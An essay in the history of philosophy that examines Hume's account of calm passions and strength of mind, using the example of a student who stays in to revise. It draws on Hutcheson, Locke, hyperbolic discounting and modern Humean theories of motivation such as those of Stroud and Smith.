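Anna's failure to notice her desire to revise explains why she doesn't report it. But she could still say that she doesn't know why she stayed in. If she says that reason moved her, she has also made a mistake about what made her stay in.

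Clara's case is the most difficult for Hume. She noticed her desire, so he cannot say it was too faint to notice, and she did not confuse it with reasoning. If she is right about what moved her, his thesis is false. His thesis therefore requires that people like her be mistaken about what moved them. Missing the passion or misnaming it helps him only by explaining how people come to make that mistake. His argument about similar feelings reasonably explains Anna's and Ben's mistakes, but it hardly applies to Clara's.

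Hume does have another answer to Clara, which is that we can learn what causes what only from experience, never just by examining the things themselves. Clara may know exactly how her desire and her judgement felt without knowing which of them made her go to her desk. She could therefore be wrong about the cause even if we can never be wrong about our feelings. Qu cites a passage in the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) where Hume accepted that people can be wrong about the motive behind their own actions.

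Under the same principle, Hume cannot settle the matter by looking into his own mind. To show that the desire moved Clara, he would need to compare her with students who agree that they ought to revise but, as far as anyone can tell, do not care about the result. If those students usually went to the party, that would be evidence that Clara was wrong about herself, but her account would become more credible if many of them stayed in and worked.

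## The general appetite to good and what people commonly call reason

Anyone who explains the student's evening by a calm desire should be able to say what she desired. Hume described two kinds of calm desire. Some are instincts that belong to human nature from the start, such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. The other kind is "the general appetite to good, and aversion to evil, consider'd merely as such".

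The instincts account for some of the conduct that people credit to reason. The mother who books a vaccination acts from kindness to her child, and a man who gives up smoking may act from love of life. But no instinct on the list would make anyone revise for a test, pay into a pension or refuse a third drink before an early meeting. In these cases a person passes up something pleasant now for something better later. We usually call this prudence, and a rationalist will say that reason produces it by comparing the two goods and choosing the greater.

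Hume needs a passion, rather than reason, to explain prudence. People can be prudent about money, health, friendship or almost anything else, so this passion can't be a desire for any one thing. The general appetite to good is broad enough to cover all of these. If Hume had only the instincts, a rationalist could accept every one of them and still attribute prudence to reason.

Hume observed in *A Dissertation on the Passions* (1757) that people often knowingly act against their own interest, so the prospect of the greatest good doesn't always decide what they do. They also often resist a violent passion for the sake of some distant plan, so present uneasiness doesn't always decide it either. He thought metaphysicians had gone wrong by picking one of these influences and ignoring the other.

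### Hutcheson's calm desire of good

The philosopher Francis Hutcheson had already described something very like the general appetite in *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728). He contrasted a calm desire for good, "as it appears to our Reason or Reflection", with particular passions towards whatever is in front of us. He distinguished a general calm desire for one's own good from selfish passions such as ambition, covetousness, hunger, lust, revenge and anger, and a general calm desire for the happiness of others from public passions such as love, compassion and natural affection.

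Hutcheson used "passion" in a narrow sense to mean a desire together with a confused sensation of pleasure or pain. Violent movements in the body accompany this sensation, which keeps the mind on the matter in hand and can stop a person from deliberating. He thought that people who seldom reflect may have many particular passions and no general desire. The remedy was to reflect often, until the general desire became habitual and stronger than the passions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson on the Emotions*, he also used the contrast to explain why people call some motives rational, which is that we approve of them when we reflect. Hutcheson had therefore traced talk of rational motives to calm desires eleven years before the *Treatise* appeared.

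According to the encyclopedia, this account of passions as confused sensations shows the influence of Nicolas Malebranche (1638–1715), a French priest and philosopher. Its survey *17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions* adds that Malebranche found an element of love in every passion. He believed that God continually inclines each mind towards good in general, and that people love particular things by directing this inclination at them. Hutcheson saw no need to suppose an innate idea of good in general, or of infinite good, and still less an inclination towards either as the source of all our particular desires. He thought it enough that people can reach such ideas by abstraction, that they desire any good that comes without evil, and that they desire whichever of two incompatible goods seems greater.

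Hume kept Hutcheson's general desire for good and his view that habit can make a calm desire the stronger one, but he changed the account of what a desire is. Hutcheson held that desire is "as distinct from any Sensation, as the Will is from the Understanding". On that account a calm desire need not feel like anything, since the confused sensation belongs only to passions in the narrow sense. Hume classed desires among impressions, so each must feel like something. His difficulty with the student who reports no desire to revise therefore comes partly from this classification. Hutcheson could have said that she had the desire without any sensation to notice.

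Hume also tied calmness less closely to generality than Hutcheson did. Hutcheson allowed that benevolence towards a particular person can be calm, but he listed revenge, anger and natural affection with the particular passions. Hume included resentment and kindness to children among the calm desires.

Hume also dropped Hutcheson's moral ranking, so for him a motive can be calm and general without being good. Hutcheson thought that our moral sense approves when calm benevolence towards everyone restrains all the particular passions, and that only someone who gives it this control can be sure of constant self-approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume distinguished this extensive benevolence sharply from the limited generosity people actually have, and accepted that they can feel real malice, which Hutcheson had thought impossible.

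### What "good" means

Hutcheson defined natural good as pleasure and natural evil as pain, and Hume generally did the same. *Hume on Rational Final Ends* (Piper 1988) cites two passages of the *Treatise* in which Hume equates good with pleasure and evil with pain. *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"* (Chamberlain) also takes Hume's theory to imply that the good is fundamentally the pleasurable. On this reading, the general appetite is a desire for pleasure and for freedom from pain, whatever their source.

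The *Dissertation* complicates this a little. Hume said there that some things are good because they please us immediately, as moderate warmth does, and others because they suit a passion we already have. An enemy's punishment is good to someone who wants revenge, and a companion's illness is bad to a friend. In the last two examples, the passion comes first and the pleasure or pain follows. This might suggest that "good" means whatever a person desires, in which case the general appetite would be a desire to get what one wants.

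However, Hume thought that people often knowingly prefer a lesser good. That would be impossible if "good" meant whatever a person wants most, because preferring the lesser good would make it the greater one. A defender of this reading could reply that the greater good is whatever satisfies more of a person's desires over a lifetime. That would make sense of knowingly choosing the lesser good, but Hume gave no sign of meaning it. Even with revenge, he called the punishment good because it produces an agreeable sensation. So "good" is better read as pleasure throughout, though many pleasures depend on passions that did not aim at pleasure.

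This also explains why Hume needed the instincts as well as the general appetite. Hutcheson had argued in the *Essay* that concern for others is not a roundabout desire for one's own pleasure. He imagines God telling a man that he is about to cease to exist, and letting him choose whether his children, friends and country will then be happy or miserable. If the man cared about them only for the pleasure their happiness gives him, he would hardly mind which he chose, but any good man would mind as much as ever. Kindness to children is therefore a separate desire. It can still give the general appetite an object, because a father who loves his daughter will be miserable if she is, and may want to avoid that misery too.

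Hume does not specify whose good the general appetite is for. Hutcheson had distinguished the desire for private good from the desire for public good, and Hume's words "merely as such" could cover both. But when Hume described prudence in the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he had in mind a person's own "more distant profit and enjoyment". The desire for one's own distant good is the part of the appetite that could have kept the student at home.

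### One desire or a summary of many

"The general appetite to good" sounds like the name of a single, constant desire, but it could also be a summary of a person's particular desires. Someone who likes tea, coffee and cocoa likes hot drinks, but her liking for hot drinks is not a fourth liking that helps explain why she puts the kettle on. If the general appetite is only a summary of this sort, it did not cause the student to revise, and Hume would have to identify a more particular desire that did.

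Hutcheson's version is close to a summary, since he required only that people desire whatever goods they notice and prefer the greater. Hume's theory of general ideas supports the same reading. As Chamberlain explains it, Hume thought a general idea is a particular idea that we attach to a word and that can call up others like it, so there is no separate idea of good in general for anyone to desire. A person who thinks of a future pleasure merely as a pleasure has a particular pleasure in mind, perhaps a pleasant smell, but does not assume the future pleasure will be a smell.

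Even so, people can want something merely because it would be good. The Athenians who voted on Themistocles' secret plan knew that it was unjust and would benefit the city greatly, but they didn't know what the benefit was. Any temptation they felt was a desire for some advantage or other, because they didn't know enough to want anything more specific. A summary of their desires for particular things would leave out this desire.

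Chamberlain takes the Athenian case to show that when we think of a good just in general terms, we can desire it only calmly. If that is right, the general appetite is the calm passion that people would most easily mistake for reason. A mother's love can become violent whenever her child is in danger, but it is hard to get excited about an unspecified advantage. But "only calmly" is stronger than Hume's wording. Hume said that not knowing the details made the Athenians' temptation less violent, and he spoke of the calm desires, including this one, as if each might sometimes be violent. Being general also did not make the Athenians' desire for advantage strong, since it lost to their objection to injustice.

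The general appetite is most plausibly a kind of desire that people have on many separate occasions, whenever they want something simply because it would be pleasant or would prevent pain. This reading lies between a single lifelong desire and a mere summary, and it fits Hume's view that passions are impressions, which come and go. If the student wants to pass because she has always wanted to be a doctor, her motive is that ambition, but if she can say only that things will go better for her, it is the general appetite. A good deal of prudence falls between these cases. A desire for money, for example, has a fairly definite object, but money is useful for almost anything.

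On this reading, Hume still has to explain why the appetite favours the greater good. Hutcheson treated this preference as part of calm desire itself. Hume could say that which course will bring more pleasure is a question of fact, which reason in the strict sense can settle, while the appetite makes the person care about the answer. A rationalist may reply that the judgement itself could make the person care, in which case the appetite would be a product of reason.

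### What people mean by "reason"

In his main discussion of calm passions, Hume said that people mistake them for reason. By the end of Book II he went further and said that calm passions are what people mean by "reason" when they talk of it struggling with passion. In Book III he applied this to impartiality. People seldom love what is far away and does them no good, and they seldom forgive anyone who opposes their interests, however justly. In such cases we say that reason requires us to be impartial but that our passions will not follow. Hume explained that "reason" here is only "a general calm determination of the passions, founded on some distant view or reflexion".

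Hume made the same claim in the *Dissertation*, where he called reason in the popular sense "a general and a calm passion" that takes a comprehensive and distant view of its object. In his example, a man who keeps to justice "from reason" acts from a calm regard for the public good, or for his reputation with himself and others. Hume also pointed out that the same evil can be the object of what we call reason and of what we call passion. While it is far off, we say that we avoid it from reason. When it comes close and horrifies us, we say that passion moved us. In both cases the motive is a passion, which becomes more agitated as the evil gets nearer.

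Reason in the popular sense thus includes more than the general appetite to good. It includes a regard for the public good and a wish to be able to respect oneself, and neither is a desire for one's own pleasure. It also seems to leave out some calm desires, such as a mother's wish to comfort one crying child, which hardly involves a comprehensive view.

If by "reason" people simply mean a calm, general passion when they talk of reason opposing passion, the student may be right that reason kept her at home. But Hume thought she was still making a mistake. In the second *Enquiry* he wrote that people call the decisions of their calm passions decisions of pure reason "by a natural abuse of terms", which implies that the term properly means something else. His view is easiest to defend if we separate what people are talking about from what they believe about it. Someone who says that the sun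 is going down is describing a real event, even if she wrongly thinks that the sun is moving round the earth. Likewise, the student is referring to something that really influenced her, but she wrongly thinks that it is the faculty she uses to work out what is true.

Klein and Matson, in *David Hume on Reason as a Passion*, conclude from these later passages that Hume largely gave up the contrast between reason and passion and came to treat reason as a calm passion. They emphasise a 1775 notice in which Hume disowned the *Treatise* as a "juvenile work" and asked readers to look for his philosophy only in his later works. They also compare the *Treatise*, where Hume said that reason requires us to be impartial, with a similar passage in the second *Enquiry*, where he spoke of our "calm judgements" instead.

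But Hume kept the contrast in the later works. He begins the section of the *Dissertation* that describes popular reason by saying that reason in the strict sense can never by itself be a motive. Klein and Matson quote this and reply that Hume does not typically use the word strictly. Even if they are right about how he usually uses it, he used the strict sense to state his thesis, and he still held that thesis. In the second *Enquiry*, which is also among the works he wanted readers to judge him by, he wrote that reason is "cool and disengaged" and "no motive to action".

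Hume could not have identified strict reason with a calm passion without contradicting his own account. The conclusions of strict reason are true or false, and on his view no passion can be either. Passions also move people to act, so if strict reason were a passion, reason could move people by itself, which Hume denies. His reply works only if the word "reason" has two meanings. The two things it stands for often operate together, which makes the ambiguity easy to miss. For example, a man who works hard from a calm desire for riches needs strict reason to work out what idleness would cost him.

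### Does the calm view decide which ends are rational?

Hume said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good" to my greater. He meant reason in the strict sense, so this is consistent with his view that the general appetite to good, which people commonly call reason, favours the greater good. Suppose the student had gone to the party while admitting that revising would make her happier in the long run. She would have acted against what people commonly call reason, because her wish for the party was stronger than her general appetite to good. But she would not have acted contrary to reason in the strict sense, since she would have believed nothing false. Hume found nothing extraordinary in this. He wrote that circumstances can make a trivial good produce a stronger desire than a greater good does, just as a one-pound weight can raise a hundred pounds if it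 is in the right position.

Some interpreters want to get more from the calm, general view. They think that it gives Hume a way to tell rational ends from irrational ones. Piper sets out a detailed argument for this, adapted from one by David Miller, before rejecting it:

1. In Book I, Hume distinguished principles of the mind that are "permanent, irresistible, and universal", such as the step from cause to effect, from principles that are weak and changeable. Philosophers accept the permanent ones because human life could not continue without them, which suggests that these principles are rational.
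2. The passions also follow uniform principles, which are causal laws like those of nature.
3. Some of these principles describe how nearness, novelty and similar circumstances distort our view of what is desirable. Others describe how people correct the distortion by taking a steady and general view, on which their calm passions depend.
4. So the principles that govern the passions are rational too, and they limit the ends that it is rational to adopt.

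Hume's texts give this argument some support. He compared correcting our feelings to correcting for distance when we judge what we see. He also wrote in the second *Enquiry* that our affections form "certain rules of conduct" when we survey their objects generally, and that people who choose present pleasure over distant goods bring disorder and misery on themselves. These passages seem to describe a standard for choosing ends.

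Interpreters disagree about what the standard would require. According to Piper, Stephen Darwall takes Hume's general view to be strictly impartial. Piper thinks the second *Enquiry* describes enlightened self-interest instead. On this reading, a person looks past the present moment to the whole of life, and learns through dealing with others which interests they share.

Piper objects mainly to the last step. We use reason to discover the laws that connect our passions with their objects, but this does not make the passions or the objects rational. A chemist can reason well about why acid changes the colour of litmus paper, but that does not make the colour rational. Similarly, we can discover that people crave a cake more when it is nearby without learning whether the craving is rational. To set a standard for ends, Hume would need a principle that makes the ends it favours rational, and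 a law about what people tend to want does not do that. The rules of property that people adopt from the general view may be good means to what they want, but that does not show that what they want is rational either.

This objection is convincing, and Piper strengthens it by asking what the general view consists of. On Piper's account, it is an awareness of other people's interests and an absence of the strong feelings that usually obscure them. People acquire it through habit and long experience of one another, not by deduction. Piper also points out that a person can be calm and biased, as the shopkeeper with the twenty-year grudge was, so calmness alone could not be the mark of a rational end.

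Another of Piper's arguments is weaker. Piper notes that for Hume a passion arises only after something has appeared good or bad to us, and infers that we must have the thing as an end before any passion for it arises. But a person can see that something would be pleasant without having it as an end. A sleepy man may know that a walk would be pleasant and still have no inclination to get up. On Hume's view the walk becomes his end when he comes to want it, so passions can still set ends as Hume's thesis requires.

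The most awkward sentence for Piper is in the second *Enquiry*, where Hume said that "the judgment here corrects the inequalities of our internal emotions and perceptions". He was explaining why we give equal credit to a good statesman at home and one in a distant country, although we feel more warmly about our own. If judgement corrects our feelings, it might correct our ends as well. Chamberlain argues that Hume was writing loosely. On this interpretation, we already feel the same calm approval of both statesmen, and we correct only what we say, by expressing that approval and leaving out our warmer feelings. The calm approval then explains the equal credit that Hume seemed to attribute to judgement. This interpretation is controversial, because many scholars think we have to correct the approval itself. But even on their view, Hume was explaining how people come to agree in praising a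 character, not showing that reason can determine what they pursue.

Piper finds only one limit on ends in Hume, which is that they must be consistent. Nobody can coherently aim both to be fashionably thin and to eat cake on demand if one really rules out the other. This limit does not help anyone choose among ends that are possible.

Piper regards the result as a serious fault in Hume's theory. John Rawls imagined a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Piper adds Howard Hughes, the American tycoon, who spent his last years drugged and alone in a dark, dirty room, watching old films and accumulating money. Piper argues that Hume has to call such people rational as long as they pursue their ends efficiently. But Hume held only that no end is contrary to reason. He did not say that efficient pursuit makes a person rational, and in Book III he denied that actions can be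 reasonable or unreasonable at all.

Hume could still criticise Hughes's life as miserable, and say that Hughes would have wanted something better if he had thought about his life as a whole. The second criticism appeals to a general appetite that Hughes presumably had. If Hughes had thought calmly about his whole life and still wanted nothing else, Hume could have pitied or disliked him but not accused him of an error of reason. The same is true of a student who has thought calmly about her future and does not care whether she passes.

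## How a calm passion can defeat a violent one

The general appetite to good gives the student one desire, but on the night of the party she feels another far more strongly. Hume has to explain how the desire she barely feels could determine what she does.

Hume thought a calm passion can defeat a violent one when it has become a "settled principle of action". In his view, nothing resists such a passion any longer, so it directs conduct without the emotion that accompanies a passing feeling. Agitation is then a sign that a desire is meeting resistance, and a poor measure of how much the desire influences conduct.

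A man who has run before breakfast for ten years may have spent his first winter lying in bed arguing with himself, feeling both the wish to run and the wish to sleep. Now he puts on his shoes and goes. He feels less than he did then, but his desire to run is more reliable.

Repetition can also make the action itself pleasant. Hume thought that we enjoy doing what has become moderately easy, and that this can give us a taste for things we first found harsh. But he also thought that when an action becomes too easy, the mind loses interest and the pleasure can turn into dislike, and that custom gives us no inclination towards anything entirely disagreeable. So habit could turn a reluctant reviser into a willing one, provided that she doesn't loathe the work and it stays a little difficult.

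Mattey also says that the settled passion has the advantage because a violent passion stirs up opposition, which weakens the passion's effects. Hume's text supports only part of this. He said that opposition accompanies every gust of passion, but also that it commonly gives the passion new force as well as new violence.

The bigger problem is that the runner no longer has a violent passion to defeat. He gets up easily because his wish to stay in bed has faded. The student still wants to go to the party, and Hume has to explain how a calm desire could win while the violent one is still present.

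*The causes of the calm and the violent passions in Hume's Treatise* (Inoue, 2013) quotes Annette Baier, who tried to reconcile a calm passion's victory over a violent one with Hume's claim that opposition inflames the predominant passion. Baier suggests that by "calm passion" Hume usually meant one that is typically calm, even if it becomes violent when opposed. This reading makes Hume consistent, but if the student's desire to revise became violent as she resisted the party, she should have noticed it, and Hume can no longer explain why she credits reason.

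Hume has a better answer available in a later chapter, where he said that when contrary passions meet, the predominant one usually grows at the "first shock", but that they may afterwards behave in other ways. If their objects are entirely different, they alternate without opposing each other, as when a man loses a lawsuit and has a son born. Perhaps the student felt a flurry when the invitation came, and by the evening her desire to revise was calm again. But the party and the revision compete for her evening, unlike the lawsuit and the birth, so Hume's example shows at most that two contrary passions can exist in one mind without a continual struggle.

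### Strength of mind

According to Hume, whether the calm or the violent passion prevails depends on the person's general character or present disposition. He used "strength of mind" for the trait of people whose calm passions usually prevail, and added that nobody has it so constantly that they never give in to a violent passion.

Hume introduced the trait while rejecting the views that the greatest good always determines the will and that present uneasiness always does. He named nobody, but Locke had held both views in turn. In the first edition of his *Essay concerning Human Understanding*, Locke wrote that the greater good alone determines the will. In the second, he wrote that desire does, and described desire as an uneasiness at lacking some absent good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, he changed his mind after constructive criticism from his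 friend William Molyneux.

Hume's evidence against the second view was that people resist violent passions for the sake of their plans, but Locke could accept this. A student who gives up a party to revise may be anxious about failing, and her anxiety is a present uneasiness. Hume needs an example of someone who resists temptation without any such uneasiness because a calm passion moves them. His argument against Locke is therefore only as strong as the evidence that calm passions move people.

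In *Of Qualities Useful to Ourselves*, a section of the second *Enquiry*, Hume observed that all people want to be happy but few succeed, and he blamed this largely on a lack of strength of mind. When a nearby pleasure catches the imagination, we often abandon our general resolutions, and a small enjoyment leaves us with lasting shame and sorrow. A man of "strong and determined temper" keeps his distant pursuits in view, and neither pleasure nor the threat of pain turns him from them. Hume thought we admire such a person even when his success does nothing for us, so our approval cannot come from self-love.

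The *Treatise* and the *Enquiry* describe slightly different traits. If the shopkeeper with the twenty-year grudge turns down a tempting bargain from the man who cheated her, her calm resentment has prevailed, so she shows strength of mind by the *Treatise*'s definition. But the *Enquiry* connects strength of mind with happiness and honour, and her grudge may bring her neither.

Neither book's description explains why the calm passion wins. To say that the student stayed in because she has strength of mind is to say only that her calm desires usually prevail. Hume came closer to an explanation when he summed up his account of the will. He wrote that calm passions can often control even the most furious violent ones when "corroborated by reflection, and seconded by resolution". He added that philosophy can account for only the larger events of this struggle.

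### How a resolution fails

In *Of the origin of government*, a section of Book III of the *Treatise*, Hume describes how resolutions ordinarily become hard to keep. He considers an action he is to perform in a year. He always resolves to prefer the greater good, whether or not it will then be the nearer one, because a year ahead he overlooks small differences in timing. As the day approaches, those differences begin to affect him. "A new inclination to the present good springs up", and he finds it hard to keep to his resolution.

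A modern formula, which Hume did not have, reproduces this pattern. Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, reports that the value of a delayed reward is best described by a hyperbola, a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A simple version is:

value = amount ÷ (1 + days of delay)

Suppose the party is worth 40 to the student and a good exam result is worth 100. She can't have both, and she would get the result four days after the party.

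| Time | Value of the party | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A year before the party | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| A week before | 5 | 8.3 |
| Two days before | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| One day before | 20 | 16.7 |
| On the night | 40 | 20 |

A week ahead, she prefers the result. Her preference changes forty hours before the party, when each is worth 15, and on the night the party is worth twice as much as the result. The figures for a year ahead fit Hume's description especially well. Four extra days hardly matter after a year's wait, so the result is worth almost two and a half times as much as the party, which is the ratio of 100 to 40. At that distance she prefers what Hume called "in itself preferable".

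Whether the student changes her mind depends on the shape of the curve. If each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, the four extra days would always reduce the result's value by the same proportion, and she would never change her mind. With other curves, as Ainslie points out in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, preferences can reverse simply because time passes.

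The formula is only a rough guide to behaviour. *In search of the preference reversal zone* found little evidence that either hyperbolic or constant-percentage models could predict when preferences would reverse. The hyperbolic models had some advantage in prediction, but the constant-percentage models generally fitted the observed choices better.

Even as an illustration, the formula doesn't fit the student's choice. With these numbers she should go to the party, but she stays in. We could make it fit by supposing that the result is worth more than 200 to her, so that her desire for it is stronger at every moment, but then we would be choosing the number to match what she did. The formula also compares only the strength of her desires and leaves out how much each one agitates her, so it can't explain how a calm desire might become the stronger one that night.

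We can extend it with the finding that people choose less impulsively when they settle a whole series of choices together. Suppose the same choice comes up every week, and on the first night the student decides for all the weeks at once. If we add up the values as they stand that night, the parties are worth more over eighteen weeks, but the exam results are worth more over nineteen. Deciding this way resembles Hume's general resolutions, and it lets her stay in without any new desire. But she has to keep regarding the evening as one of a series, and she could easily tell herself that a single party makes no difference.

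### Can people make their calm passions stronger?

McIntyre (2006) notes in *Strength of mind* that Hume wrote surprisingly little about what strength of mind is or how anyone achieves it. McIntyre argues that Hume's theory of the passions can still provide a defensible account of it, and compares it with autonomy, a person's capacity for self-government. Other interpreters disagree about how far Hume thought people could develop strength of mind through their own efforts.

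In *Of the origin of government*, Hume was pessimistic about curing his preference for the present. He wrote that he might try study and reflection, his friends' advice, or frequent meditation and repeated resolution, and then supposed that he had found them all ineffectual. He was doubting the remedy of his predecessor Hutcheson, who had recommended frequent reflection as the way to strengthen the calm desire for good. Hume concluded that people cannot change their natures and must instead change their situation, by appointing magistrates who have an immediate interest in enforcing justice.

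Kopajtic (2015), in *Cultivating Strength of Mind*, thinks Hume said so little about how to acquire strength of mind because he saw limits to people's ability to reform themselves. On this interpretation, people need government and other outside structures to develop strength of mind, which is therefore "indirect, artificial, and social". For Hume, artificial virtues such as respect for property depend on human conventions, while natural virtues such as kindness to children do not. Kopajtic thinks strength of mind falls awkwardly between the two.

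Cotugno finds in Hume a direct method, based on habit, that individuals can use to cultivate the trait, though it is difficult and seldom succeeds. Cotugno rejects the view that only indirect and social methods, such as state punishment or pressure from other people, can cultivate it. In the direct method's most sophisticated form, people become connoisseurs of their own minds, and recognising regularities in how they think enables them to alter those regularities. The student might notice, for example, that she gives in only on evenings when she has put off starting until after dinner, and begin at five instead.

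Hume's list of failed remedies is less of an objection to Cotugno than it first appears, because it includes only thinking, taking advice and resolving. It omits practising an action, which Hume thought makes us both better at the action and more inclined to do it. He also said that calm passions backed by resolution "often" control violent ones, so he can't have thought that resolution always fails. Kopajtic's interpretation is strongest for justice across a whole society, which is the subject of the passage on government. Someone who only wants to pass an exam has less need of a magistrate, though she may want other outside help, such as a friend to look after her phone.

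Inoue finds two accounts of the will in Hume, and they suggest different ways of resisting temptation. In the chapter on the motives of the will (*Treatise* 2.3.3), according to Inoue, Hume followed Hutcheson in treating calm and violent passions as different types. Calm passions aim at our greatest good, and violent ones aim at some immediate interest. Strength of mind belongs to this account and depends on a person's character. In the chapters that follow (from 2.3.4), the same passion can be calm or violent depending on the situation of its object, so people can influence what they do by changing how the object appears to them.

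Inoue also denies that the second account presents violence as a defect. Rachael Kydd read these later chapters as a description of how inadequate ideas come to move us. Inoue replies that Hume thought moderate mental excitement pleasant, and even necessary to keep the mind from becoming listless.

Inoue draws the line between the two accounts too sharply, since the chapter on motives already treats resentment as sometimes calm and sometimes violent, but the accounts do differ in practice. The student could revise every evening until her desire to revise is strong and calm, or she could make the desire more violent by picturing herself opening her results. The second method might keep her at home, but one violent passion would then have defeated another, and she would be unlikely to mistake the stronger one for reason. Of these two methods, only habit lets a calm passion defeat a violent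 one, as Hume's reply requires.

### Does choosing to strengthen a desire bring reason back?

Suppose that in September the student decides to make a habit of revising in the evenings, and works out a routine to form it. A rationalist can say that reason governs her after all. Reason may not have defeated her wish to go to the party on the night, but she used it months earlier to choose which of her desires should grow strong enough to defeat that wish.

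Hume can answer that the student had a motive for her choice. He wrote that he "may very much regret" his own weakness for whatever is near and try to free himself from it. Regret is a passion, and it motivates him to look for a remedy. The student likewise starts from a wish to do well, or from dislike of how last year went. She uses reason to work out how practice affects desires, which is a question of cause and effect, and Hume had always assigned such questions to reason.

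She doesn't need strength of mind to begin, either. In September no party is near, so her desire to do well has little to overcome. Hume made the same point about government when he wrote that this infirmity of human nature "becomes a remedy to itself". People prefer the greater good when both are distant, so they can take precautions before the lesser one tempts them. In the worked example, a week before the party, the student values the result 3.3 more than the party. She would then accept any inconvenience smaller than 3.3 to commit herself to staying in, but forty hours before the party she would accept none.

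Resolution is harder for Hume to explain. By the night of the party, she can remember that she preferred in September to revise, but remembering this does not make her prefer it now. If the resolution still influences her, Hume has to explain this by some desire she has that evening, perhaps to avoid feeling ashamed tomorrow or to be a person who does what she decided. Such desires are common, and he mentioned both shame and honour when he discussed strength of mind. But a rationalist will say that she keeps her resolution because she sees good reason to. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether she would still have stayed in if she had not minded breaking her resolution.

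## Is the appeal to calm passions made up to save the theory?

Whenever the student's case has seemed to count against Hume, he has explained it with another calm desire. She wanted to pass, or to have things go well for her in general, or to avoid feeling ashamed tomorrow. A critic may suspect that Hume can always add a desire that nobody noticed, in which case his thesis would survive every counterexample, whether or not it is true.

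Philosophers call a move ad hoc when its only purpose is to protect a theory from evidence against it. Hume invites this charge by saying that calm desires are "more known by their effects" than by how they feel. In the student's case, the effect is that she revised. The rationalist accepts this and disputes only the cause, so her revising can't support Hume's explanation over the rationalist's.

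It can be reasonable to infer an unseen cause from its effects. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus straying from its predicted path, they attributed this to an unknown planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there with a telescope. Mercury was straying too, and some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's path without it. Both proposals were reasonable at the time, but only Neptune was confirmed by evidence independent of the orbit it was meant to explain. Hume's critics ask what independent evidence could confirm a calm passion.

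In *Hume* (1977), Barry Stroud complained that Hume "does not prove, or even make very plausible" the claim that some feeling or passion is present whenever a person acts. According to Qu, Stroud also thought that we can detect calm passions only through the effects Hume attributes to them. Rachel Cohon, in *Hume's Morality* (2008), finds the appeal to calm passions "inadequate" if Hume meant observation to support it. She is not defending rationalism. According to *Reason, Morality, and Hume's "Active Principles"* (2008), she interprets Hume as denying that reason alone motivates people but allowing that beliefs do, as well as passions. On that interpretation, he may not need a hidden passion in every case.

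Shaw defends a Humean theory in *Hume's Theory of Motivation*, but he says the appeal to calm passions is "a lame argument" if those passions are just very faint or imperceptible feelings. He points out that people often notice no such feeling when they act after calm deliberation or from habit.

The charge concerns Hume's evidence. If the critics are right, the student may still have had a calm desire to revise, but Hume would not be justified in saying that she did.

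### Making the thesis true by definition

Stroud's remedy was a dispositional account of desire. He suggested that wanting something might simply be a readiness to do whatever you come to believe will lead to it. The student revised because she came to believe that revising would help her pass. If wanting to pass takes nothing more, she wanted to pass, whether or not she felt anything.

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defended a similar view, which he developed in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He relied on a distinction between two directions of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire aims to make the world match it. Suppose the student believes that she knows chapter four, and then fails every practice question on it. The belief is at fault, and she ought to give it up. If she wants to know chapter four, the same result does not count against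 her wanting to. It gives her something to do. (Writers label the two directions in opposite ways, so it is safer to say which side has to change.)

Smith (1987) denied that every desire has to feel like something. In *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, lecture notes on Smith's paper, Holton (2009) allows that hunger may have to be felt. But he notes that people can be distracted even from hunger, as soldiers in battle can be from their wounds. It is unclear whether the feeling has then gone or the person just hasn't noticed it.

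Direction of fit leads quickly to Hume's thesis, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that aims to make the world match it.
3. Any state with that aim is a desire.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

The student revised for a reason, so she had a desire. She may object that she was moved by the judgement that she ought to revise. John Bricke applied direction of fit to Hume in *Mind and Morality* (1996). According to Qu, he accepted that judgements about what is good or right can play the main part in explaining an action, and concluded that such judgements cannot really be beliefs. On this view, if the student's judgement set her goal, it was a desire expressed in the words of a belief.

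These definitions protect Hume's thesis from the student, but they also remove most of what his opponents were denying. Shaw points out that Stroud accepts Hume's claim that reason alone never produces action and that the philosopher Thomas Nagel rejects it, although both think a person can have a desire without any special feeling. Nagel holds that concern for one's own future can move a person by reason alone. For him, saying that the prudent person "desires" her future good may just be another way of saying that she has a motive. A rationalist can therefore accept the new definition and still hold that reason alone can produce action.

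Smith's 1987 paper drew a similar complaint that same year. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a comment in the same journal, credited him with clarifying the debate but argued that he had missed the central issue between the two sides, and that his arguments would not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

### Egg-breakers and Higgs bosons

Qu argues that any attempt to make Hume's thesis true by definition faces a dilemma. If we use "egg-breaker" for whatever breaks an egg, then it is certain that egg-breakers break eggs. But if you find a smashed egg, you learn nothing from being told that an egg-breaker did it. Similarly, if a desire is just whatever sets a person's end and moves her, then when we are told that a desire moved her, we learn only that something did.

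Hume despised explanations of this kind. He mocked ancient philosophers for attributing any puzzling phenomenon to "a faculty or an occult quality" and thinking that this ended the inquiry. He also meant his thesis to refute his opponents, but it can't do so on this definition. As Qu points out, a rationalist could agree that only passions set ends and add that reason is one of the passions.

The alternative is to put more into the definition, for example by requiring an egg-breaker to be hard and heavy. The claim that only egg-breakers break eggs is then informative, but we cannot justify it without observing how eggs break, because boiling water might crack them too. Hume held that, as far as we can tell without experience, "any thing may produce any thing". If a desire is a particular sort of mental state, with a character of its own, then only experience can show that nothing else moves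 people. Building that claim into the meaning of "desire" would rule out reason as a cause in advance. Qu thinks this would be a mistake even for someone with no loyalty to Hume, since modern theories of causation also treat causal connections as contingent.

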